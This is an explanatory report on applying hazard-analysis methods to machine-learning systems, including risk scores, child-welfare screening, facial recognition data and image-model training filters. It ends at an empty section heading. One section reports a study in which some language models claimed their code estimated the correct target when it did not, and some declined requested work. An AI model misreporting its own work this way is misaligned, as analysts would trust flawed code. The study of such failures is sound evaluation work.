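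Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce NarxCare's published performance. They built similar input variables from California's monitoring database and from a large set of insurance claims, then trained several types of model. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the 0.75 that the company reports. But their target differed from the company's. The California database contains no diagnoses, so they counted patients who received medication for opioid use disorder as cases. This target reflects access to treatment as well as illness, and it misses many patients who get methadone from specialised clinics. Wang and colleagues therefore do not claim that the company's figure is wrong.

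The mix of people in the company's data could explain part of the difference. The company's study had about one death for every 100 survivors because the researchers chose how many survivors to include. Suppose a model tested on 1,000 deaths and 100,000 survivors correctly flags 570 of the deaths and wrongly flags 190 survivors. Its precision is 570 / 760, or 75%. If only 100 people die for every 100,000 survivors in the population where doctors use it, the same model would correctly flag 57 deaths and still wrongly flag 190 survivors, and its precision would fall to 57 / 247, or 23%. These population figures are illustrative, but precision would fall wherever deaths are rarer than in the test data.

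The same problem affects how users understand the score. The Nevada sheet gives people who score 901 to 990 an odds ratio of 329, which means their odds of dying are 329 times those of people who score 200 or less. If the odds in the lowest group were 1 in 100,000, the odds in the highest group would still be only about 1 in 300. A study that selects its own ratio of deaths to survivors can estimate the odds ratio, but it needs other data to estimate the odds in the lowest group. The development team could be required to report absolute risk in the population where doctors use the score.

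### Whether such a score could increase overdoses

Jatho and colleagues suggest that reducing diversion might increase deaths instead of preventing them. They note that diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted monitoring programmes, while the overall overdose death rate rose. These national trends cannot establish that the programmes caused the rise in deaths, because the supply of illegal drugs was also changing and death rates might have risen even faster without the programmes. The trends also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the database behind it.

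Kilby (2016), in *The economics of pain management*, used better evidence for a related question. States introduced prescription monitoring laws at different times, so she could compare places with and without them. She found that restrictions on prescribing reduced opioid overdose deaths by about 12%, the opposite of what Jatho and colleagues suggest. But she studied the laws, not the risk scores, and a score could have a different effect if it led doctors to refuse the wrong patients.

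Kilby also found evidence for part of their reasoning. A smaller supply of illicit prescription opioids pushed people towards heroin in the short run, while fewer medical prescriptions reduced demand for heroin in the long run. The restrictions also led to more pain among hospital patients and more missed work among injured and disabled people. She roughly estimated the yearly costs at $12.1 billion and the benefit from lives saved at $7.3 billion. An analyst who counted only overdose deaths would call the restrictions a success without weighing the lives saved against the untreated pain and lost work.

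It is therefore still a hypothesis that the score increases overdoses. Researchers could test it the way Kilby tested the laws, by comparing places that adopted the score at different times. In a hazard analysis, the possibility is enough reason to ask what happens to patients after a refusal, as long as nobody reports the hypothesis as a finding.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

A team can also choose the wrong target even when everyone agrees on the aim. Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health needs. Databases don't record need directly, so developers use a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) described a widely used algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Zhang and Coston (2026) write in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* that the cost predictions appeared accurate for both Black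 and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

This can happen whenever one group receives less care for the same illness. Suppose spending is $2,000 per chronic condition in group A and $1,500 in group B, and the programme admits patients whose predicted cost is at least $12,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would admit group A patients with six conditions, but group B patients would need eight. An audit comparing predicted with actual costs would find no error in either group.

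If the model predicted the number of conditions and the team set the threshold at six, patients in both groups would qualify at the same level of illness. Patients in group B with six or seven conditions would now get help. If the programme had no extra places, the threshold would have to rise for everyone, and some patients in group A would lose theirs. The new target could also understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because they have fewer recorded diagnoses. A team should therefore check any proxy against several other measures of need, separately for each group.

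Cost is a suitable target for an insurer setting next year's budget, who needs to know what care will cost, including any effects of unequal access. The same target is unsafe when someone uses the prediction to decide who needs help, so the description of an unsafe control action has to include its context.

Jatho and colleagues say STPA could have revealed the need to check for racial and socioeconomic disparities early in the algorithm's development. That seems plausible if the analysts had listed unequal access to care as a loss and asked how illness leads to spending in each group. STPA would prompt analysts to list the loss, but asking about spending requires someone who knows how patients get care and why some don't.

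### How past decisions distort the recorded outcome

Even a target that represents the right concept can mislead if earlier decisions changed the recorded outcomes, a problem Zhang and Coston call decision dependency. In one of their examples, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report for investigation or screen it out. The workers want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do nothing. The records show whether someone reported the child again within six months, but many of those children had received an investigation and services in the meantime.

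Suppose two groups of children differ both in their risk and in how workers treated them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share screened in | 80% | 10% |
| Later reports among children screened in | 10% | 10% |
| Later reports among children screened out | 50% | 20% |
| Overall rate in the records | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19% |

A model trained on all the records would give group A a slightly lower score than group B. But without help, a child in group A is two and a half times as likely to be reported again. The children in group A look safe because investigation and services worked, and a hotline that followed the model would stop providing them.

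In Zhang and Coston's notation, X is what the records contain about a child before the decision, T is 1 if workers screened the child in and 0 if they did not, and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had without intervention. The team wants to estimate E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with those characteristics. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under workers' past decisions.

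The simplest correction is to train only on children whom workers screened out, since E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0] under certain assumptions. This gives 50% for group A and 20% for group B. A team can instead weight each screened-out child by 1 divided by the probability that workers would screen out a similar child. In group A that probability is 0.2, so each screened-out child counts as five. Zhang and Coston also accept a model trained on both screened-in and screened-out children with the decision as an input, if the team sets that input to "screened out" when making predictions.

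These methods assume that, among children with the same recorded characteristics, the screening decision is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without intervention. That assumption fails if workers screened in the children whose callers sounded most frightened and nobody recorded how the callers sounded. The screened-out children would then be safer than screened-in children with the same recorded characteristics, and the corrected model would underestimate the risk to the screened-in children. There must also be some screened-out children of every type. If workers always investigated reports about newborns, the data could not show what happens to newborns without an investigation.

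The prescription-drug score may have the same problem. A patient who loses a prescription, turns to street drugs and dies is recorded in the training data as an overdose death. The model may then associate the patient's earlier prescriptions with overdose, even though losing them contributed to the death. Removing such patients from the data would not be enough, because the doctor needs estimates of the outcome both with and without the prescription.

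Even after the estimate is corrected, someone still has to choose the programme's aim. Zhang and Coston note that employment services can offer training to people with the worst prospects or to those who would benefit most. Suppose one person would earn $8,000 without training and $9,000 with it, while another would earn $15,000 without it and $21,000 with it. The first person has the greater need, but the second would gain $6,000 from training, compared with $1,000 for the first. Data can help estimate all four earnings figures, but the choice between these two people depends on whether the programme aims to prioritise need or benefit.

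### How data scientists choose a target

Data scientists usually have to work with data that somebody else collected for another purpose, whereas textbooks on measurement assume that people define a concept first and then collect data to measure it. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose targets in past projects and how they would approach a hypothetical one. "Bricolage" means making something from whatever materials are available.

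The interviewees tried to choose a target that represented the concept (validity), was simple, could be predicted well, would carry over to other settings and did not require too many resources. When a target failed one of these criteria, they might swap it for another or combine several outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues found that this approach sometimes produced good solutions that would have been hard to plan in advance. The study covered only 15 people from two fields, so it can show what considerations affect these decisions, but not how often they lead to a bad target.

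According to Guerdan and colleagues, Passi and Barocas followed a corporate data science team for eighteen months in an earlier study and saw it repeatedly redefine its prediction task as it learned what data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. When the team could not get the data for one outcome, it switched to another.

Switching to a more predictable target can improve test results even if the new target is less valid. For example, a team could predict next year's opioid prescriptions from this year's much more accurately than it could predict overdoses. If it switched to predicting prescriptions, its test results would improve immediately, and a manager who saw only those results might approve. In STPA terms, the team gets prompt feedback about predictability and little or none about validity. A suitable requirement is that the team explain every change of target to someone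 who understands the original aim and can reject the change.

Combining outcomes can also cause problems. The health records company Epic has an opioid risk score that covers both overdose and opioid use disorder. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports a test of the score on 704,764 primary care patients. More than 2,000 of them had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and the system had flagged 185 of those, at most about 9%, as high-risk.

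In Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, a critic named Webster calls it a mistake to combine overdose and the disorder, because either can occur without the other. He belongs to a policy group that has petitioned against NarxCare, so he is not neutral, but the distinction matters for treatment. Combining the outcomes gives a team more training cases. However, if diagnoses greatly outnumber overdoses, a model could score well overall while finding few of the people who will overdose. The team should report results for each outcome separately.

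This way of working also affects when to do a hazard analysis. STPA works down from losses, while the data scientists in these studies often started from the data. If a team completes its analysis in the first month and changes the prediction target in the third, the analysis no longer describes what the team is building. The team would need to repeat at least the third and fourth steps of STPA each time it changes the target.

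### Whether language models frame the problem correctly

Data scientists increasingly ask large language models to write their analysis code, which can mean letting those models choose the prediction target. Zhang and Coston cite a 2026 study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Analysts may therefore put up little resistance to a bad suggestion from such an agent.

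Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would correct for decision dependency. They asked for code to predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment, using seven versions of the request that gave different amounts of guidance. In all three settings, correct code had to estimate the outcome without intervention. Each model answered each version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them for child welfare, which produced 9,240 responses. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

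| Guidance in the request | Setting | Correct code, August models | Correct code, September models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| | Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| | Employment | 20% | 78% |
| How the intervention affects outcomes and when people will use the predictions | Child welfare | 51% | 100% |
| | Healthcare | 57% | 99% |
| | Employment | 51% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and procedure | Child welfare | 99% | 100% |
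| | Healthcare | 100% | 100% |
| | Employment | 99% | 100% |

The newer models needed only a plain description of the situation to write correct code almost every time. Without one, they usually failed in child welfare and healthcare. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because economists have studied that dataset for decades, so the training data may have included discussions of it. If so, results on an unfamiliar problem may be closer to those for child welfare and healthcare.

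Of the newer models' child-welfare responses without guidance, 57% explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but included code that ignored this. Most of these also warned that the code did not estimate what the risk would be without intervention, but an analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning. Some of the August models' responses were worse because they claimed to estimate the right target when their code did not.

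When Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all the code was correct. But only 2.4% of the correct responses from the August models, and 21.1% of those from the September models, named any assumption the method depends on. A user could therefore receive correct code without learning to ask whether hotline workers had acted on information missing from the records.

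The study used another language model to grade the responses, although its judgements of the code agreed with an author's in 104 of 105 checks of the newer models. Nobody ran the code, and the child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. The study also didn't test whether a model would reject a bad proxy. In the healthcare setting, code counted as correct if it properly estimated what cost would be without the programme, even though cost is a poor measure of need.

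The results suggest that development teams should require whoever asks for the code to first write down the decision, the outcome that matters for it, and how past decisions affected the records. A reviewer should then check which records the code trains on instead of relying on the explanation that comes with it.

### When not to build a model

A team that works through these questions should sometimes conclude that it has no suitable target. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists abandon projects when none of their strategies is good enough with the resources they have. Abandoning the project is right if every available proxy leaves out the people the system is meant to help, or if past decisions were so uniform that the team cannot tell from the data what would have happened under a different decision.

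A good target may not be enough to justify a model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a prediction system is a change of policy, and that an organisation should compare it with its other options. These include continuing with staff judgement or a simple eligibility rule, or spending the money on the service itself. If a clinic has ten places for addiction treatment and 300 people who need one, a better ranking changes who gets the ten places, but 290 people still go without.

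Liu and colleagues collect mixed evidence on such systems. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used data to identify struggling students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The students also received advice, so the trial does not show what the predictions achieved alone. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts found weak effects or none. Identifying pupils who are likely to drop out helps them only if the school can also offer them something useful.

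In 44 child-welfare responses from Zhang and Coston's experiment, the language model declined to build what they had asked for. All 44 came from the August models, and 43 came from a single model. Zhang and Coston advise people to take such objections seriously but not to depend on them.

In the STPA study of the prescription-drug score, the development decisions begin with defining the problem, so the analysis does not consider whether anyone should build a score. Analysts could add that decision as a control action. For example, commissioning a score would be unsafe when doctors have no treatment to offer the patients it flags, because they may then only be able to respond by refusing the prescription. But the development team usually cannot decide to fund more treatment instead. The state health department, or whoever else pays for the system, makes that decision, so the analysis has to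 include that funder as a controller.

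## Selecting, filtering and updating the data

Developers train a facial recognition model on one collection of photographs, and investigators use the system to search another, a database of named people. A fault in the training photographs can affect every comparison the system makes, while a fault in the database mainly affects the people whose records are wrong and anyone the system confuses with them.

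Jatho and colleagues do not separate the two collections. They analyse four decisions about photographs in the first of the development team's three control loops: which photographs to include, when to update them, how much to trust each source, and how to process and balance them. The table below summarises what they say can go wrong, with a dash for each cell they left empty.

| Decision | If omitted | If made | If made too late | If too little or too much |
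|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission criteria | Tampered and mislabelled photographs come in | Needed photographs stay out | The model may train on unethical or illegal data | Too loose: tampering, mislabelling. Too strict: missing people, few photographs of each person |
| Updates | Photographs go stale and new adults are missing | Attackers get new openings | – | Too rarely: photographs go stale |
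| Source weighting | Less trusted photographs can replace trusted ones | – | – | – |
| Processing and balancing | False matches, missed matches, unequal performance | New errors, possibly worse for some groups | – | – |

Six of the 16 cells are empty. In their study of the prescription-drug score, Jatho and colleagues wrote "N/A" where a category did not apply. Here they left blanks, so readers can't tell whether the team found no hazard or did not look for one. At least one blank looks like an oversight. In the drug study, they linked both too much and too little data normalisation (putting variables on a common scale) to biased data and excessive errors, but they made no such entry for processing photographs.

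### Which photographs to admit

Without admission criteria, the system takes in whatever it finds. Jatho and colleagues link this to nine hazards, including tampered photographs, mislabelled photographs and unequal performance across demographic groups. They note that one American company with federal contracts reports a database of more than 30 billion photographs, collected from sources including social media, news articles and company websites. Nobody can inspect that many photographs, so software has to apply the criteria.

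Strict criteria cause other problems. If a team accepts only sharp photographs taken from the front, the database will contain fewer of the poor images that lead to false matches, but the perpetrator may be missing from it or appear in only one or two photographs.

Adding more people to the database makes investigators more likely to find a perpetrator, but it also exposes more innocent people to false matches, since only people in the database can be matched. A team that thinks only about missing perpetrators will therefore tend to include too many people. The loss of privacy that Jatho and colleagues list is a reason to limit how many are included.

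Setting selection criteria late is hazardous because a model may already have learned from photographs that the team should have excluded. Deleting the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so the team may have to retrain it.

Jatho and colleagues mention unethical and illegal data in this entry, but the hazards they link to the entry are mislabelled photographs, mismatched identities, badly detected faces and self-reinforcing feedback loops. No hazard on their list directly covers using a photograph that the team had no right to use, though leaked identities and unauthorised use of the system come closest. An analyst should add the use of such photographs as a hazard, so that any requirement to check permission has a stated reason.

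### When and how often to update

A face database that nobody updates gets worse over time, because faces age and people who have reached adulthood since the last update are missing. Jatho and colleagues link a lack of updates to six hazards, including outdated photographs and investigators' unjustified confidence in the results.

The analysis links updating to eight hazards, including tampered photographs and attacks that frame an innocent person. For the deployment loop, where the team carries out the updates, it adds mislabelled photographs and mismatched identities. A missing perpetrator, a false match and a false non-match are hazards of both updating and not updating. The analysis therefore has to specify conditions under which the team may update and conditions under which it must, rather than a simple rule for or against updates.

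Counting faulty photographs would not settle what those conditions should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 photographs in a database become too old to be reliable each year. The team replaces them all, but 0.5% of the replacements carry the wrong name. By count alone, the update looks like an improvement, because it removes 200,000 stale photographs and adds only 1,000 mislabelled ones.

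Stale and mislabelled photographs cause different harm. A stale photograph will often make the system miss someone, while a mislabelled one can put an innocent person's name on the perpetrator's face. The system would then correctly match the face but return the wrong name. A stricter threshold would not prevent this, and an investigator would not catch the error by comparing the two photographs, because both show the same person.

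The team could therefore write constraints such as these, with "TBD" marking a number still to be set:

- The team shall not leave a photograph in use for more than TBD years without reviewing it.
- The team shall not add a photograph until it has checked the person's identity against a second source.
- If the team finds a faulty update, it shall reverse the update and tell the police which searches relied on it.

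To meet the third constraint, the team has to keep earlier versions of the database and a record of searches, and it must plan how to do this before the first update.

Jatho and colleagues also say that updating too frequently gives tampered and mislabelled photographs more chances to enter the data. This is true if each update brings in additional photographs or leaves less time for checking. But splitting the same 200,000 photographs into 12 monthly batches would not by itself increase the number of errors. The number of photographs the staff can check matters more than how often they update. If they can check 10,000 a month, they can safely replace only 120,000 a year, so the team must hire more people or decide which of the 200,000 to replace first.

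### Which sources to trust

Two sources, such as a passport office and a social media account, may have different faces for the same person. Source weighting determines which one the system uses. Jatho and colleagues say only that, without weighting, less trusted data can more easily replace trusted data. They link this to tampering and to attacks that frame someone.

For example, a criminal might upload 20 pictures of his own face under another man's name. If the system counts every photograph equally, the 20 uploads outweigh the other man's single passport photograph. Giving the passport photograph 50 times the weight of an upload would stop this attack, but not one with 60 uploads. A rule that uploads can never override a passport photograph would stop both attacks.

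Weighting can create hazards too, although Jatho and colleagues list none for this decision. The police usually know whose face is in a booking photograph, but they take one only when they arrest somebody. If a team relied mainly on these photographs, its best pictures would be of people the police had already arrested. Searches might then return those people more often, leading to more arrests and more photographs. The study lists "reinforcing classification feedback loops" as a hazard, so an analyst could have linked it to weighting.

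### How to process and balance the photographs

Before photographs enter the system, software typically finds each face, crops the picture and rotates it so that the eyes line up. The team may also balance the collection so that no person or group dominates it. Jatho and colleagues link skipping these steps to five hazards. They also warn that the techniques can add errors, and may add more for some groups than for others.

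A team that balances its training data across groups still has to test the model on each group separately. Suppose a training collection has 90,000 photographs of group A and 10,000 of group B. The team can discard 80,000 photographs of group A or use each photograph of group B nine times. Both methods make the numbers equal without adding any new faces from group B.

The order of the steps can also matter, although Jatho and colleagues have no entry for it. If a team copies photographs to balance the collection before dividing it into training and test sets, copies of the same photograph can end up in both. The test will then overstate the model's performance, because the model will do well on faces it was trained on.

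In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues give an example in which both the order and the duration of a step matter. A team preparing data for an algorithm that predicts reoffending uses a filter to remove unusual records. The filter could cause harm if the team runs it before dealing with missing values, or if it continues to remove data while the system is in use. The second problem falls under actions that stop too soon or continue too long, a category that Jatho and colleagues dropped from their rubric.

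### Two methods applied to the same filters

Before developing PHASE, its lead author compared STPA with FMEA, which lists how each part or step can fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to text-to-image models. It drew on the same interviews and workshops as PHASE's storyboarding case.

They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other models in a product, and using the product to plan a video. Little is public about how companies prepare data for these models. They therefore took their list of steps from the published description of the data behind Parti, a Google model. Six filters remove the following:

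- records containing sensitive data
- text that is not in English
- images with adult content
- text associated with adult content
- images that do not match their text well
- text that consists mostly of numbers

For the FMEA, Rismani and colleagues asked how each filter could fail and found 22 failure modes. In six, the filter was missing or did not work at all, in six it removed too little, and in six it removed too much. The other four involved unintended behaviour. Ten failure modes concerned performance, such as image quality, and 12 had clear social or ethical implications. For example, if a filter for adult content misses some images, the finished model may help someone make sexual pictures of a person who never consented.

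Rismani and colleagues defined three hazards for the STPA: a training set with low-quality text-image pairs, one with harmful content, and one that lacks diversity. The controllers were two human teams and an automated filter. The responsible ML team sets requirements for filtering and the dataset, and the product team designs filters and chooses their thresholds. The analysis found 22 unsafe control actions, each linked to at least one hazard.

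The equal totals are a coincidence and don't show that the methods are equally good. Failure modes and unsafe control actions are different things, and the count of each depends on how finely the analyst divides them and when the analyst stops. The counts differed slightly at the other stages, with 14 failure modes and 16 unsafe control actions for combining the models, and 11 failure modes and 9 unsafe control actions for use.

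The same person led both analyses, which drew on the same interviews and workshops, so an idea from one could easily have influenced the other. Readers can't check all 22 unsafe control actions for the data stage, because the appendix table that should list them repeats the list from another stage. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that none of them had ten or more years of safety engineering experience.

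### How FMEA ranks failures

An FMEA team gives every failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10 and multiplies them to get a risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how likely the cause is. Detection measures how hard the failure would be to notice, so 10 means the team would almost certainly miss it. The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

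Suppose a filter for non-English text removes new English words. With invented ratings of 6 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detection, the risk priority number (RPN) is 6 × 7 × 8 = 336. If somebody starts reading a sample of the removed text each month, the detection rating might fall to 3 and the RPN to 126. This calculation is a simple way for the team to record the benefit it expects from a new check.

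Multiplying the ratings is disputed because they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The scores Rismani and colleagues gave the filter for sensitive data show why this matters.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removes too little | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The filter removes too much | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
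| There is no filter | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

The most severe failure has the lowest RPN. A team working down this list would address the loss of harmless data before the lack of a filter for sensitive data. That might be reasonable if a missing filter is rarer, but the ranking also depends on the arbitrary spacing of the severity scale. Suppose the ten grades of severity were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The order of severity would stay the same, but a missing filter would now score 512 × 4 × 2 = 4,096 and a filter that removes too much would score 128 × 7 × 2 = 1,792, reversing their ranking.

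Multiplying the ratings can also hide important differences. Ratings of 10, 2 and 3 give the same RPN as ratings of 3, 4 and 5, which is 60. The first set could describe a rare but catastrophic leak of medical records, and the second a fairly common nuisance.

Disagreements about severity can also change the RPN substantially. In the invented example of the language filter, an artist whose vocabulary disappears might rate severity at 8, giving an RPN of 448, while a product manager might rate it at 3, giving an RPN of 168. People who rate social harms are often not the people who suffer them, so the team should record whose ratings it used. It should also review every failure with a very high severity, whatever its RPN.

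STPA avoids these problems because analysts don't score anything. However, their list of unsafe control actions is unranked, so a team that can't deal with all of them at once still has to choose which to address first. The team can trace each action back to the losses it could lead to and ask stakeholders which losses matter most, but this also requires judgement.

### What each method found

Both methods revealed the problem with new words. A filter that removes non-English captions may also reject English ones with words that are new or that only some social groups use. The image model then never learns what those words mean. Rismani and colleagues point out that new words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the model may be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe.

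They believed nobody had reported this problem before. They did not test a real filter, so the problem remains a plausible prediction. Developers could check it with little effort by collecting captions that contain recent words from several communities, running the filter on them, and comparing the share it removes with the share it removes from ordinary English captions.

STPA also found that the responsible ML team may give its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. Rismani and colleagues linked this delay to all three hazards. The FMEA doesn't list it among the filter failures, because a late requirement is not a fault in any filter.

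The FMEA came close to the STPA result, though, because it listed the lack of a requirement as the cause of the missing filter. FMEA analysts could have gone further by listing "write the filtering requirements" as a process step and asking how it could fail. The results therefore differ partly because of where the analysts started their list of steps. Analysts using STPA are less likely to overlook this step because they have to draw the teams and what passes between them.

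Rismani and colleagues rated a missing filter at 2 for detection because the model developers would check before training that somebody had filtered the data. Without that check, the rating might be 9, and the RPN would rise from 80 to 360, the highest of the three. FMEA analysts record such a check as an existing control, while STPA analysts also have to ask who makes it and whether that person gets the information needed.

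Rismani and colleagues suggest that teams start STPA before FMEA, because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change a single step. The people who run a process, such as data preparation, know enough to carry out an FMEA of it, but an STPA needs people who understand how the teams and models fit together.

### Missing feedback between those who make data and those who use it

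In PHASE's diagram of data preparation for text-to-image models, a responsible AI analyst gives safety requirements to product managers, who pass them to data scientists. Rismani and colleagues found no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst, who can ask them to remove sensitive data but won't learn whether they did or what else they removed. In the 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues described a similar gap at a later stage, where the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the results of the filter that checked its pictures.

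The gap is harder to close when the people who made the dataset work somewhere else. In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues observe that model developers often use datasets that another group collected and processed at a different time. Suppose such a group uses a language filter that removes new words from a dataset, then releases the dataset. A year later, a company trains an image model on it, and artists complain that the model doesn't understand them. The company adjusts the model and tells nobody. The group still believes the filter works, so it uses the same filter for its next dataset.

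In this example, the company chose the dataset without knowing what the filter had removed, and the dataset's creators didn't know what happened when somebody trained a model on it. An analyst should look for both gaps, because a company could publish excellent bug reports and still choose its next dataset without knowing how it was filtered.

Recent work on language models suggests that these conditions are common. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about their training data, distinguishes several sources, including public datasets, web crawls, data licensed from others, and data from a company's own products. People outside the company have already made some of the decisions about what to include in public and licensed datasets.

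According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), most large-scale training still uses mass-collected data, with little regard for the licences of the original works. It names Olmo, a language model trained on the curated Dolma dataset, as an exception. When a developer collects text from the web without contacting its authors, those authors have no obvious way to learn how the model used their work or to correct it.

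Users can report problems with a finished model, but often too late to affect the data behind it. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release language models openly. The paper cites earlier research showing that most such projects involve few outsiders before release. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, users tend to move quickly to newer models, and contributors work more on improving performance than on fixing faults. These findings concern models, not datasets, but users who move on after a few weeks are unlikely to trace a fault back to the data.

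There are exceptions. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries took part in BigScience, which developed the language model BLOOM, and a newer project, Marin, makes its whole development process public from the first day. People outside such projects can object to their data decisions before training ends.

Information about a dataset can also be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audits datasets used to make models safer in different languages. In two cases, a description implied that native speakers had written the text, but the dataset's methods section contradicted it. A developer who read only the description would have a wrong process model, in STPA terms, and might skip a check by native speakers that the dataset needed. For several datasets, the auditors had to piece together basic facts about each language from scattered tables. They recommend that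 creators report the size, origin and format of the data for every language.

Accurate information about a dataset helps only if somebody can act on it, and a developer with no experience of reducing bias in training data may not recognise a warning in the documentation. *Advancing Data Equity* (2025) reports that only 6% of the practitioners it covers had this experience, the lowest share for any area of experience listed. The share of teams with access to such experience may be higher, since one specialist may serve many colleagues.

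None of these works shows that missing feedback caused a particular harm. They show that model developers often depend on decisions made by people they may never speak to, and that descriptions of those decisions can be incomplete or wrong. This is enough to justify requirements such as the following:

- Dataset creators shall publish how many records each filter removed, with a sample of the removed records where privacy allows.
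- Model developers shall record which version of a dataset they used and report faults in it to a named maintainer.
- If a dataset has no maintainer, model developers shall test the effects of its filters themselves or use other data.

The last requirement is necessary because public datasets can remain in use long after their creators have moved to other work, and asking for better feedback achieves nothing if nobody is there to receive it.

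Rismani and colleagues suggest that the missing feedback may mean a company needs somebody to approve the quality of a dataset. STPA's categories apply to this approval too, since an approver could fail to review the dataset, accept a bad one, or respond too late. A late approval is especially risky when training is expensive. If the approver finds before training that a filter has removed thousands of harmless captions, they can have the captions restored at little cost. Once the model is finished, correcting the same mistake may mean paying to train it again, and a manager with a launch date will have a strong reason to refuse.

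## Why success metrics that include social and ethical impacts count as a safety control

Whether that manager refuses depends partly on which numbers the team reports. A success metric is a measure a team uses to decide whether a system is good enough. A team building a facial recognition system could count how often a search returns the right person, how often it returns an innocent one, or both. If the team counts only how often it returns the right person, it will keep any change that finds more perpetrators, even one that also returns many more innocent people.

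Jatho and colleagues treat the choice of metrics as a control action, and leaving out social and ethical impacts as an unsafe one. The argument has four steps:

1. A development team adjusts a system in response to feedback, such as test results.
2. The team's metrics determine much of what that feedback contains.
3. A harm that the feedback does not reveal cannot lead the team to change anything.
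4. Choosing the metrics therefore constrains the team's later decisions, which makes it a control action. Omitting social and ethical impacts can let a hazard arise, which makes the omission unsafe.

A team may still learn about a harm that nobody measures from a complaint or a newspaper, but usually after somebody has suffered it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, developers often found biases by accident or reacted only after outsiders reported them. One group of practitioners had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful biases.

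The fourth step depends on treating a metric as feedback and the decision to use it as a control action. Listing the decision as a control action makes somebody responsible for it and prompts the analyst to ask whether the metrics might come too late or cover too little. This is an advantage over recording a missing metric in STPA's fourth step, as a reason why the team set a threshold too loosely.

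A metric also needs a limit to work as a control. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "criterion" for the value that separates acceptable behaviour from a hazard. For example, a team could measure the share of searches that return an innocent person and set the criterion at 1%. Without the criterion, a team that measured 3% would not know whether to act.

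### The entry in the facial recognition table

Jatho and colleagues list "Define Social and Ethical Success Metrics" as a control action in the loop for problem framing and data decisions, and they link its omission to eight hazards. They do not explain each link, but plausible explanations are easy to think of.

| Hazard | How missing metrics could contribute |
|---|---|
| Wrongly issued warrant | Nobody counts how often a search leads police to the wrong person |
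| Investigator's unjustified confidence | Police see one accuracy figure, with no warning about blurred photographs or large databases |
| Evasion of face detection | The tests include only people who are not hiding their faces |
| Unauthorised or unethical use | Nobody records what the searches are for |
| False match | The team accepts more false matches in return for more hits |
| False non-match | A team that worries only about false matches makes the threshold too strict |
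| Unequal performance across demographic groups | An average hides the group with the worst results |
| Face not detected, or the wrong part of the image taken for a face | Photographs in which the software finds no face drop out of the test |

They link insufficient metrics to the same eight hazards. They have no entry for metrics that come too late, although they call it hazardous to define the problem after building the model. A team that chooses its metrics after seeing the results can pick the ones that make the system look good. Late metrics also leave people exposed to any harm the system causes before it is measured. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the British government commissioned an independent bias test in winter 2023 of software that police forces were already using to search the Police National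 Database.

The entry also doesn't cover metrics that mislead the team, the problem most objections to the argument raise. Like many entries in the table, it lacks a context. An analyst could write the unsafe control action in full as "the development team does not measure how often searches return innocent people from each demographic group when police will use the results to seek warrants, which leads to false matches and unjustified confidence."

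The earlier analysis of the prescription-drug score contained no such control action. Its development loop had five control actions: defining the problem, defining the objective function, selecting the data, selecting the input variables and normalising the data. The team also marked omission as "N/A" for all five. The two teams shared members, so the difference probably reflects what they learned between the analyses. STPA's categories apply only to actions already in the diagram, so a team that overlooks metrics when drawing the diagram will not find them by filling in the table.

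### From narrow metrics to a wrongful arrest

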